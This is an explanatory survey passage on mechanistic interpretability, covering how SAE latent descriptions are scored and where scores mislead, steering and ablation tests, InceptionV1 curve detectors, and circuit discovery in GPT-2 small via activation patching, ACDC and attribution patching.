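*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used activation tests to train an explainer that describes new latents without running tests or receiving example texts. The method inserts a latent's direction into the explainer's residual stream, and the explainer writes a description. The direction fits there because the explainer is a version of the network under study.

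The explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions. It then writes six candidate descriptions for each of several thousand latents, and another model writes four texts from each candidate. A candidate's score is the highest activation any of its texts produces. The explainer is then trained to prefer the best candidate to a plausible one that scored clearly lower, and the whole process repeats.

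He and colleagues tested the new explainer on 300 new latents in each of six layers, two from each of three models. Its descriptions had a generative accuracy between 2.7 and 9.3 percentage points higher than the best competing descriptions, which GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had usually written. The gain was much larger over Neuronpedia's default descriptions, which the weaker GPT-4o mini had written. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it was 24.5 points (95% confidence interval 20.2 to 28.8). In one layer of Gemma 2 27B, however, only 27% of the sentences written from the new explainer's descriptions activated the latent strongly enough.

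The training reward closely resembles the measure on which the explainer did best. He and colleagues used different prompts for training and testing, which reduces the risk that the explainer learned to exploit one prompt. But rewarding the highest activation favours descriptions that name one strong trigger over those that cover everything the latent responds to. For a latent related to the Dart programming language, a text written from the new description reached an activation of 135.5, compared with a previous high of 80.6 on Neuronpedia. This shows that the description names a powerful trigger, but not that it covers the latent's weaker activations.

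An ablation study by He and colleagues supports this worry. When they raised the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy rose, but the descriptions became worse at identifying the latent's effect on the network's output. They suggest that the selection had narrowed the descriptions' meaning. Some newer explainers use evidence about both what activates a latent and what the latent does to the output. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026), for example, uses both to revise its descriptions.

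### High scores without a description

The tests so far assume that the scorer's success comes from the description. Chen checked this by measuring how well a simple rule could do without the description on 1,001 past fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia. The runs covered 500 randomly chosen latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B had each scored about half of the runs. A run typically had twenty active passages and five silent ones.

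Neuronpedia's software built each passage from the 17 tokens around the latent's strongest activation, so the peak was on the ninth token in 91% of the active passages. It marked every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, which nearly always included the ninth. In the silent passages, it marked tokens at positions drawn by a random number generator that restarted from the same seed each time, and these positions almost never included the ninth.

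The rule "answer yes if the ninth token has a mark" therefore scored a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models, which had the description, scored 0.838. Another rule, which used only the number of marks, scored 0.969 because silent passages averaged 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9.

The stored runs don't record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the silent passages instead fell at random, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880. With 3.6 marks spread over 17 positions, the ninth token would have one by chance in about a fifth of the silent passages, and the rule would get those wrong. It would then beat the models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is no clear difference. The counting rule doesn't depend on where the marks fall, so its score of 0.969 is more robust.

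The models may not have used the cues that a rule can exploit. Chen found only 16 passages for each of three scorers, on 50 latents, in which the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer. Eleven were active passages with no mark on the ninth token. The scorers correctly accepted nine or ten of them, a rate at least as high as for other active passages. The other five were silent passages with a mark there, and the scorers rejected all of them. These results show no sign that the models followed the ninth token, but 16 passages are too few to rule it out. Scorers also tended to do better on latents for which the counting rule did better, so they might have used the number of marks.

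Chen's result therefore shows that a score of 0.838 can't by itself be evidence for the descriptions, because a rule can score higher on the same passages without them. It doesn't show that the descriptions are bad or that the scorers ignored them.

To test whether scorers use descriptions, Chen removed the cue and switched to simulation. On Neuronpedia's passages, predicting activity only on the middle token gave an average correlation of 0.73. Chen cut new 64-token passages from web text, with the peak at a random position, and the same prediction scored 0.003. On these passages, the commercial model Jev scored 0.331 for 49 latents, but 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions so that each latent had the wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Both models must therefore have been using the descriptions.

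Jev's score was higher on Neuronpedia's passages, at 0.478, and 44 of the 49 latents scored lower on the new passages. The new passages were also longer and had a different mix of active and silent text, so the cue may not explain the whole drop. The latents ranked fairly similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen found no clear evidence that the cue had changed the ranking, using criteria fixed in advance, but this was a small test with one scorer.

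The cue is a bigger problem when someone trains a scorer on such data. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages, and it scored 0.526 on new latents. The same model trained with blank descriptions scored 0.438, so most of what it had learned didn't require the descriptions. On the passages with random peak positions, the model trained with descriptions scored only 0.193.

Some other software also has cues that simple rules can use. Newer Neuronpedia runs on Gemma 2 2B use longer passages in which the peak can be anywhere, so the middle-token rule barely works, but the counting rule scored 0.981 against 0.794 for the models, on only 12 latents. The current version of delphi, EleutherAI's software, always marks the same position in silent passages, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, uses detection, which doesn't mark tokens,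 so these rules can't be used on it.

### Finding the passage or finding the token

OpenAI's mixture of strong and random excerpts has a different weakness. A simulator can score well by recognising which excerpts are active, even if it can't tell which tokens in them are. Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

r = w √(1 − ηₐ²) √(1 − ηₚ²) + b ηₐ ηₚ

Here w is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and b is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. ηₐ² is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between excerpts, and ηₚ² is the same share for the predictions.

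Predicting each excerpt's true average activation for all its tokens would score ηₐ. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, ηₐ averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's original simulations scored 0.160. OpenAI's files also list the five strongest excerpts first, so predicting activity on the first five scored 0.227. GPT-4 didn't see that order, so it can't have exploited it, but the comparison shows how much of the available score comes from telling excerpts apart.

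It also affects comparisons between scorers. Jev scored 0.197 on these neurons, 0.037 more than GPT-4, but about three quarters of that lead came from telling excerpts apart. On Chen's own passages with random peak positions, by contrast, 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from predicting the right tokens within a passage.

### What to report with a score

Chen recommends publishing each score next to the score that the best rule ignoring the description gets on the same examples. The description deserves credit only if the scorer beats that rule and loses its advantage when the descriptions are shuffled. The rules tried should include ones based on position, the number of marks and the order of the examples. For simulation, the part of the score that comes from within passages should be reported separately.

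Researchers can also remove most of the cues when they build the test, by cutting passages at random positions and giving silent passages the same pattern of marks as active ones. Chen proves that any rule based only on the marks would then score 0.5 on average, but hasn't yet built such a test. The explainer and the scorer should get different texts, which is easy to get wrong. In delphi, 10 of the 50 test examples for each latent had also gone to the explainer. The activations need checking too. When Chen recomputed Neuronpedia's activations, the typical correlation with the stored values was 0.08 without the marker that opens a text and 0.98 with it.

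To establish precision, a report should give the unit's firing rate and the rate of false predictions on ordinary text, using a sample large enough to measure the false-prediction rate. If a scorer makes no mistakes on n silent examples, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 silent examples. Even with an error rate of 0.1%, the unit in the earlier example would have a precision of only 46%. The sample should also include near misses, like "won't" for the "can't" latent, because these are rare in random text.

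Researchers should also report which models wrote and judged the descriptions and how they chose the units. Zhang and Wang found that the latents with the largest share of the total activation tended to have worse descriptions than the rest. In six SAEs, the average gap ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points, depending on which two models wrote and judged the descriptions. An average over randomly chosen latents would mostly reflect the less active ones, which matter less for tracing what the network does.

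Two further comparisons take more work: running the same procedure on a network with random weights, and having experts check a sample of the descriptions by hand.

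## Testing whether the network uses the feature as described

A good score shows that a description predicts a unit's activity on text like the text the explainer saw. The description could still fail on other inputs, and the network might not use the unit at all. Researchers can check other inputs easily, because they only need to run the network and record the unit's activation. To find out whether the network uses the unit, they have to change its value and trace the effects, which takes more work and gives results that are harder to interpret.

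### New text

The easiest test is to apply a description to text that wasn't used to write it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that 79% of randomly chosen SAE latents got a rule for when they fire, but only 26% passed a test on held-out tokens. If both percentages are shares of all the latents sampled, two thirds of the rules failed. Held-out tokens from the same collection can expose a rule that fits only chance patterns in the sample, but not one that holds only in that collection, like the themes seen in BERT's neurons. Some of the new text should therefore come from other collections.

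Rare properties may hardly appear in ordinary text, so Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had GPT-4.1-mini write new examples. For each latent, they gave the model 15 passages on which the latent fired, but no description, and asked for ten more like them. A latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. In a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents they studied had a description score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (1.7%) on a fifth or fewer.

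The new passages don't seem to be at fault. Annotators who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. But each latent was tested on only ten passages, and a latent that fires on 70% of similar texts would fire on half or fewer of them about 15% of the time. Chance could therefore explain some of the 82, though hardly any of the 23. The 6% also comes from an easier subset, because Tian and colleagues had dropped latents that fired too rarely or that stopped firing when the example passages were shortened, leaving 2,061 of 10,000.

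### Inputs written to break the description

A researcher can also write inputs on which the description and a rival description disagree, as SAGE did with "won't". The cleanest are minimal pairs, two inputs that differ only in the named property. For example, "Jean Dupont habite à Lyon" and "Jean Dupont lives in Lyon" have the same names and meaning but are in different languages. If a supposed French detector fires on both, it may be responding to the names. If it fires only on the first, the names alone are not enough to activate it, but the word "habite" might be, so the researcher needs many pairs with different words. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that do SAE research, makes a similar comparison by scoring how well a latent separates texts about a concept from neutral and confusable ones.

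Researchers looking for latents that detect reasoning have often done the opposite. They compared worked-out solutions with other text and picked the latents whose activity differed most. But the two kinds of text also differ in subject and style, and worked-out solutions are full of words like "wait" and "let". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, repeated this selection in 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning text. They recorded each latent's highest activation in each 64-token passage and ranked the latents by Cohen's d:

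d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

Ma and colleagues chose the top 100 in each configuration as candidates. They then took ordinary text and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each candidate on reasoning text, sometimes with the words that usually came before them. In each configuration, this raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the candidates by at least 0.2 standard deviations.

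That range includes weak effects, and it counts the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. The paper's main results break down the effects for 14 configurations, or 1,400 candidates. Activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations for 44% of them, by 0.5 to 0.8 for 12%, and by 0.2 to 0.5 for 18%. The rise was negligible for the other 26%. Inserting a few words therefore strongly raised activation for nearly half of the candidates, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these latents detect reasoning.

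Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the surviving candidates. For each latent, Gemini 3 Pro proposed a pattern that the latent might detect, wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning passages that activated the latent most. A text without reasoning counted against the latent if it activated it above half its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted against the latent if activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. It classified none of the 248 latents as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236. Many of the latents responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

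The result is strong evidence against the claim that any of these latents responds to reasoning, however it is worded, and to nothing else. It doesn't show how often the latents misfire on natural text, because a determined search can find a few exceptions to most descriptions. Running the same procedure on a unit already known to track some broad property would test whether any unit can pass. Ma and colleagues also note that a network could spread information about reasoning over many latents, in which case no single one would pass.

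They suggest that the SAE's sparsity penalty favours simple cues. Suppose the activation on reasoning text has a cue of strength 1 in one direction, plus a varying part of typical length 1 spread evenly over 100 other directions, so that its strength in each is usually about 0.1. With latents for all 101 directions and a penalty of 0.4 times the total strength, the best code subtracts 0.2 from each strength and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while their bound implies that the code keeps, on average, less than 6% of the varying part's squared length. This calculation assumes an ideal dictionary, so it shows how the problem could arise but doesn't show that it did.

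### Exceptions that the description leaves out

A unit can activate on almost every instance of a property and still fail to activate on a few. A list of texts that activate the unit will never show these exceptions, so researchers need another way to tell where the property is present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's activations, to identify the first letter of a word. They then looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe.

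One latent in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) of 0.81. Yet it did not fire on "short", even though a probe for the first letter detected the S and the model could spell the word. A latent specific to "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the S probe as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Ablating it impaired the model's choice of first letter far more than ablating any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe before ablating it, the effect disappeared, which showed that the "short" latent was carrying the information about the S. They call this feature absorption.

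The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" contains both at strength 1. Two separate latents would need a total strength of 2, but one latent pointing halfway between them can reproduce the same activation at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Because "short" always starts with S, merging them doesn't reduce accuracy. In a toy example with four known features, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the broader feature into the latent for the narrower one.

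To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues collected the words the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for that letter fired. They counted a word as a case of absorption when one other latent had by far the largest ablation effect and had a direction at least slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. They think this rate understates the problem, because it misses words on which several latents share the absorbed information or the main latent fires weakly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

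The measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because attention has already moved the information about the first letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating anything at the word's own position has little effect. The version in SAEBench avoids this problem by measuring how much each latent contributes to the probe instead of ablating it, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains. It therefore works in more layers, but does not give direct evidence that the network uses the absorbed information.

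### Ablation and steering

Researchers can test whether the network uses a unit by ablating it or by steering, which means adding a multiple of the unit's direction to the activations. Both tests need a control, because almost any large disturbance changes the output. He et al. amplified a latent and two random latents on the same prompts, such as "I think", and asked a judge which of the three sets of continuations fit the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

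Ma and colleagues steered with the top three candidate reasoning latents from one layer of Gemma 3 12B, adding each at twice its highest activation on reasoning text. Without steering, the model scored 26.7% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 37.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With each latent in turn, it scored 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% on AIME, and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% on GPQA. The abstract calls these changes "minimal", but two of the latents cut the GPQA score by about half or more. Amplifying the latents didn't improve the model's reasoning. There was no comparison with a random direction of the same size, so we can't tell whether the losses came from what the latents represent.

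A latent may also describe the input well but have little direct effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave latents in two Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score is high when the tokens that activate a latent are also the tokens whose logits its direction raises. The output score is high when amplifying the latent makes the model more likely to produce the tokens whose logits its direction raises. Latents in the early layers tended to have high input scores, latents in the late layers tended to have high output scores, and few had both. A layer 8 latent that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it did nothing useful, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a layer 22 latent that had an input score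 of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

Arad and colleagues report that dropping latents with low output scores makes steering two to three times as effective, but this compares their filtered results with the published SAE results on AxBench, a steering benchmark. Their set-up scored higher than the published one even without filtering. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the published score was 0.191, and theirs was 0.293 before filtering and 0.546 after. In another layer, the published score was 0.140, and theirs was 0.387 before filtering and 0.470 after. Filtering alone therefore improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in the first layer and 1.2 in the second.

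### What later components read

A unit in the middle of a network affects the output mostly through later units, so it helps to find out which later units it affects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) starts with two middle-layer features that look almost identical. Both typically fire on the word "green" and in related contexts, and both raise the scores of green-related tokens. In a prompt that asks for the colour of grass, both are active on the same token. Inhibiting one changes the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other changes nothing.

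The two features have different effects because they connect to different later features. The one that changes the answer feeds features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other mostly feeds features for hex codes, the numbers that specify colours in web pages. The researchers predicted that this second feature would matter for a question about hex codes, and inhibiting it did change the model's hex value for green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. They ranked the connections by multiplying the weights linking two features by a measure of how often the features are active together, so that connections that rarely matter on real text rank low.

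They then built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
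|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts, and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts, and its main downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The model did little better than chance when given only the activating texts, which are the usual basis for a description. Downstream features helped more than output tokens, but the ranking was poor even with all the information. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample. The groups were also deliberately hard, so the scores don't estimate how well descriptions predict steering effects in general.

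### When an intervention misleads

Steering can produce the predicted behaviour even if the network doesn't normally use the unit that way. Steering often pushes activations to values that never occur on real inputs, and later layers may respond to those values through computations that real inputs never trigger. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention move activations outside their natural range. This shift can be harmless, but it can also activate a hidden pathway that produces the result the researcher expected.

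In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured this by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved normally. Interventions could still activate them, and switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. One experiment searched for a direction that would flip the model's choice between "he" and "she". In models where the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their natural range, 81 to 100% of the successful interventions got most of their effect through the planted pathways.

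This shows that the search exploits hidden pathways when they exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary models have many. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes relied on later neurons being outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for a search on subject–verb agreement that excluded the direction known to carry the answer. The check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

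Some researchers try to rule out the problem by showing that the altered activations still look normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the original activations and those after its interventions. But unaltered activations at the same positions mostly had similarities of at least 0.997 with one another, so a value just above 0.99 would be unusual. Liu and Chen also found that some common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism on the pronoun task. They did better with a test that holds later neurons within the ranges seen in normal runs with the same output and measures how much of the effect disappears.

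Failing to find an effect doesn't refute a claim either. The prompt may be wrong, as it was for the hex-code feature. The information may already have moved elsewhere, as it had after layer 17 in the spelling experiments, or another latent may carry it for that word. The network may have a second route to the same answer, or later layers may make up for the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that a behaviour may depend on several directions together, so changing one does little. A missing effect is stronger evidence against the claim when the researcher has tested several prompts, layers and strengths, and when the same method finds an effect for a unit known to matter.

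### Curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) makes a thorough case that ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1 each detect curves at a particular orientation. It breaks this into separate claims, including that curves themselves cause the neurons to fire, that the neurons respond to a wide variety of curves, and that they have no meaningful second function.

Cammarata and colleagues first synthesised images to activate the neurons. This always produced curves, even when they rewarded variety among the images, so a neuron is unlikely to have a second trigger that activates it as strongly, though it could have one that activates it weakly. To check for weaker triggers, they sampled photographs evenly across the activation levels of one neuron, 3b:379, and Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the activations. The photographs that activated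 the neuron strongly nearly always contained clear curves.

But many of the photographs that activated the neuron most were of clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. The team used the weights to find which parts of each photograph had excited the neuron, and these were the curves. The evidence at low activations is weaker. The neuron fires on about 11% of image patches, usually weakly, and clear or imperfect curves account for only about 55% of its total activation. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and misfires, partly because the same analysis revealed faint curves in photographs that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. That may be right, but a tool that highlights whatever excited a curve detector could make curves easier to see. Labels from people who didn't know the hypothesis would be better evidence.

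Drawings let the researchers change one property at a time. The neuron responded to simple drawn curves at up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and largely ignored colour and brightness. This rules out the objects and textures that accompany curves in photographs as the cause of its response. Sharp angles activated it partially when one side lined up with the preferred curve, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner. It is therefore a curve detector with some response to straight edges. Tiny changes in a drawing could also change its activation dramatically.

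When the team rotated photographs, each neuron's response faded as its neighbour's rose, which we would expect if the neurons detect the same shape at different angles. The ten neurons do not cover every orientation, but other neurons that respond to two orientations partly fill the gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors, and some previously uninterpretable neurons contribute to these.

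The connections provide evidence that doesn't depend on choosing images. *Zoom In* describes how the curve detectors receive positive input from earlier curve detectors arranged along the curve, and negative input from those with the opposite orientation. These inputs give a mechanism for the response and show no obvious second cause, although many small weights remain unexplained. Later neurons that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors, which is evidence that the network uses them.

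Finally, the team used its account of the weights to build curve detectors, setting every weight by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the artificial neurons respond to drawn curves much as the real ones do across a range of radii and orientations. A vague or badly mistaken account would be unlikely to produce a working copy. But this comparison used only drawn curves, so the real neurons might also respond to something else, and *Zoom In* accepts that a rare second trigger remains possible. The investigation took months, although the team had expected it to take a week.

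## Finding a circuit and naming its parts

Researchers can also start from something the network does and search for the parts that produce it. They have to guess both which parts matter and what each one does. Papers often report these two guesses as one, but either can be right while the other is wrong.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual routine for finding a circuit. Researchers choose a behaviour, write prompts that bring it out and pick a number that measures it. They decide how finely to divide the network, for example into attention heads or single neurons. Then they intervene on the parts and connections, removing as many as they can without losing the behaviour.

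The standard example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification.

### Prompts and a measure

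Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, which they filled in from a list of 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Every name, place and object was a single token, so the words lined up from one prompt to the next.

The main measure was the logit difference. A logit is the score that the network gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so the measure picks out the parts that choose between the names but misses parts that only detect that a name should come next.

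Activation patching also needs a second, "corrupted" prompt that differs from the original. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows how the choice of this prompt determines what researchers can find. If Mary gives the drink instead of John, the right answer becomes "John", and patching between the two prompts reveals the parts that carry the identity and position of the indirect object. If a third person gives the drink, no name occurs twice, and patching reveals the parts that depend on the repetition. Patching cannot reveal a part that behaves the same way on both prompts.

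### Patching one component at a time

The researcher runs the network on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt. In a third run, also on the corrupted prompt, they replace one component's activation with its saved clean value. The normalised patching effect is the share of the lost behaviour that this restores:

patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

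Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted one and 1.4 after patching one head. The effect is (1.4 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 2.4 / 4.0 = 0.6, so patching the head restores 60% of the gap between the two prompts. A head would score 0 if patching it changed nothing, and below 0 if patching it pushed the model further towards the wrong name.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction by copying a corrupted activation into the clean run and measuring how much of the behaviour breaks. The two directions can give different results. Suppose a component C works only if both A and B give it the right signal. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, and corrupting only one does nothing.

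A component can have a large effect even when the network also needs other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and one neuron that combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, because its clean value already includes the head's contribution.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much of the indirect-object circuit they could find by patching one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured the logit difference and swapped the names in the corrupted prompt, they detected three of the four heads in one important class but only one of the three that write the answer. All the heads they detected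 were in the published circuit, so the method's errors here were missed heads.

Zhang and Nanda also found that the results depended on how they corrupted the prompt. When they added random noise to the repeated name instead of swapping names, head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10) seemed to hurt performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise pushes the network into states that normal text never produces, so they recommend swapping in similar words.

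### Patching one connection at a time

Patching a whole head changes everything that comes after it, so it can't show which later parts use the head's output. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes a head's effect on one chosen receiver. They save the model's activations on the original prompt and on a prompt with three unrelated names. They then rerun the original prompt with the sending head set to its value from the three-name prompt and all other heads held at their original values. They record what reaches the receiver in this run. In a final run, they give the receiver that recorded input and let everything after it respond normally. If the logit difference drops a lot, the connection matters.

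They started at the output and worked backwards. Patching the connection from each head to the output showed that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 contributed most to the right answer. At the end of the prompt, these heads put an average of 59% of their attention on Mary. The team guessed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, and tested this by applying the heads' output weights directly to the representations of names. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

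The team next asked why the name movers attend to Mary and not John. A head chooses where to attend by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, then copies information, the "values", from the tokens that match. By path patching into the name movers' queries, the team found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect those queries. Patching those connections made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the team called the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

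These four heads could be passing on either John's name or his position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. When the names were random but in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name but the wrong position, it fell to −0.99. The heads therefore mainly give later layers the position to avoid. Tracing the signal one step further back, they found that the position information comes from heads that detect the repeated name.

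The final circuit had 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Claimed role | Main evidence for the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Find the earlier copy of a repeated name | Two of them attend to earlier copies of a token in random sequences |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about a token to the next position | They attend to the preceding token in random sequences |
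| Induction | 4 | Find the token after the earlier copy | Two of them do this in repeated random sequences |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer attention away from the repeated name | Patching them changes where the name movers attend |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output | The copying test |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to | The copying test with the sign reversed |
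| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers fail | Their influence grows when the name movers are ablated |

Pruning a model down to a circuit requires a cutoff for what to leave out. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads using a 2% threshold on their effect, which they call arbitrary. The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but only 1.1% of the combinations of head and token position, because most of them matter at only one or two positions. The team left every MLP running. The model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit describes how the heads work together but omits computation that the behaviour needs.

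### Which parts matter and what each part does

The backup heads show that a guess about which parts matter can be well supported while the guess about what those parts do is partly wrong. When the team ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss. The team selected the backup heads by their influence after this ablation, which is evidence that they matter. But only four of the eight closely resemble name movers, though the shared name implies that they all do the same job. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies John, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers John's score.

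For other classes of heads, the gap between the evidence and the proposed role is smaller. On random sequences, the two main induction heads behave like induction heads elsewhere, which usually predict that a sequence will repeat. In this circuit, later heads use their output as a signal about position, but the team didn't investigate how. It also skipped some planned checks of the duplicate token heads' weights for lack of time. Patching clearly shows that the negative name movers lower the right answer's score, but the suggestion that this helps the model avoid large penalties for overconfidence is speculation.

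Researchers can test an account of the roles by using it to predict the model's behaviour on new prompts. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating Mary as well should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This supports the general idea that the model detects duplicates, but not every detail of the seven classes. The team also notes that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit.

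Researchers now also ask AI agents to name the roles of components. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can recite a version of the published answer for the indirect-object circuit, so that circuit is a poor test of how well agents do this.

### Automating the search

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the whole network as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. It works from the output back to the input, one edge at a time, replacing the edge's signal with its value from a corrupted prompt. It then compares the model's predictions with the original ones using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. If the replacement raises the divergence by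 less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

In one test of GPT-2 small's ability to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. But trying edges one at a time takes up to 32,000 interventions, and the result depends on the threshold, the measure and sometimes the order in which ACDC tries the edges. The order can matter when either of two routes is enough for the task, because ACDC can remove the one it tries first without hurting performance and must then keep the other.

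ACDC also tends to miss parts that work against the behaviour, like the negative name movers. Removing such a part improves the logit difference, so a search scored only on preserving that difference tends to discard it. With KL divergence, ACDC recovered these heads only at a very low threshold.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced a much faster method, edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of each intervention instead of performing it:

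estimated effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the measure changes as the activation changes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients, are enough to score every edge. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores. EAP can't use the KL divergence as ACDC does, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so all the gradients there are zero.

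The estimate can be badly wrong because it assumes that the measure changes at a constant rate. Suppose the measure rises by 1 for each unit of activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0, patching lowers the measure by 1. But the gradient at the clean value is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

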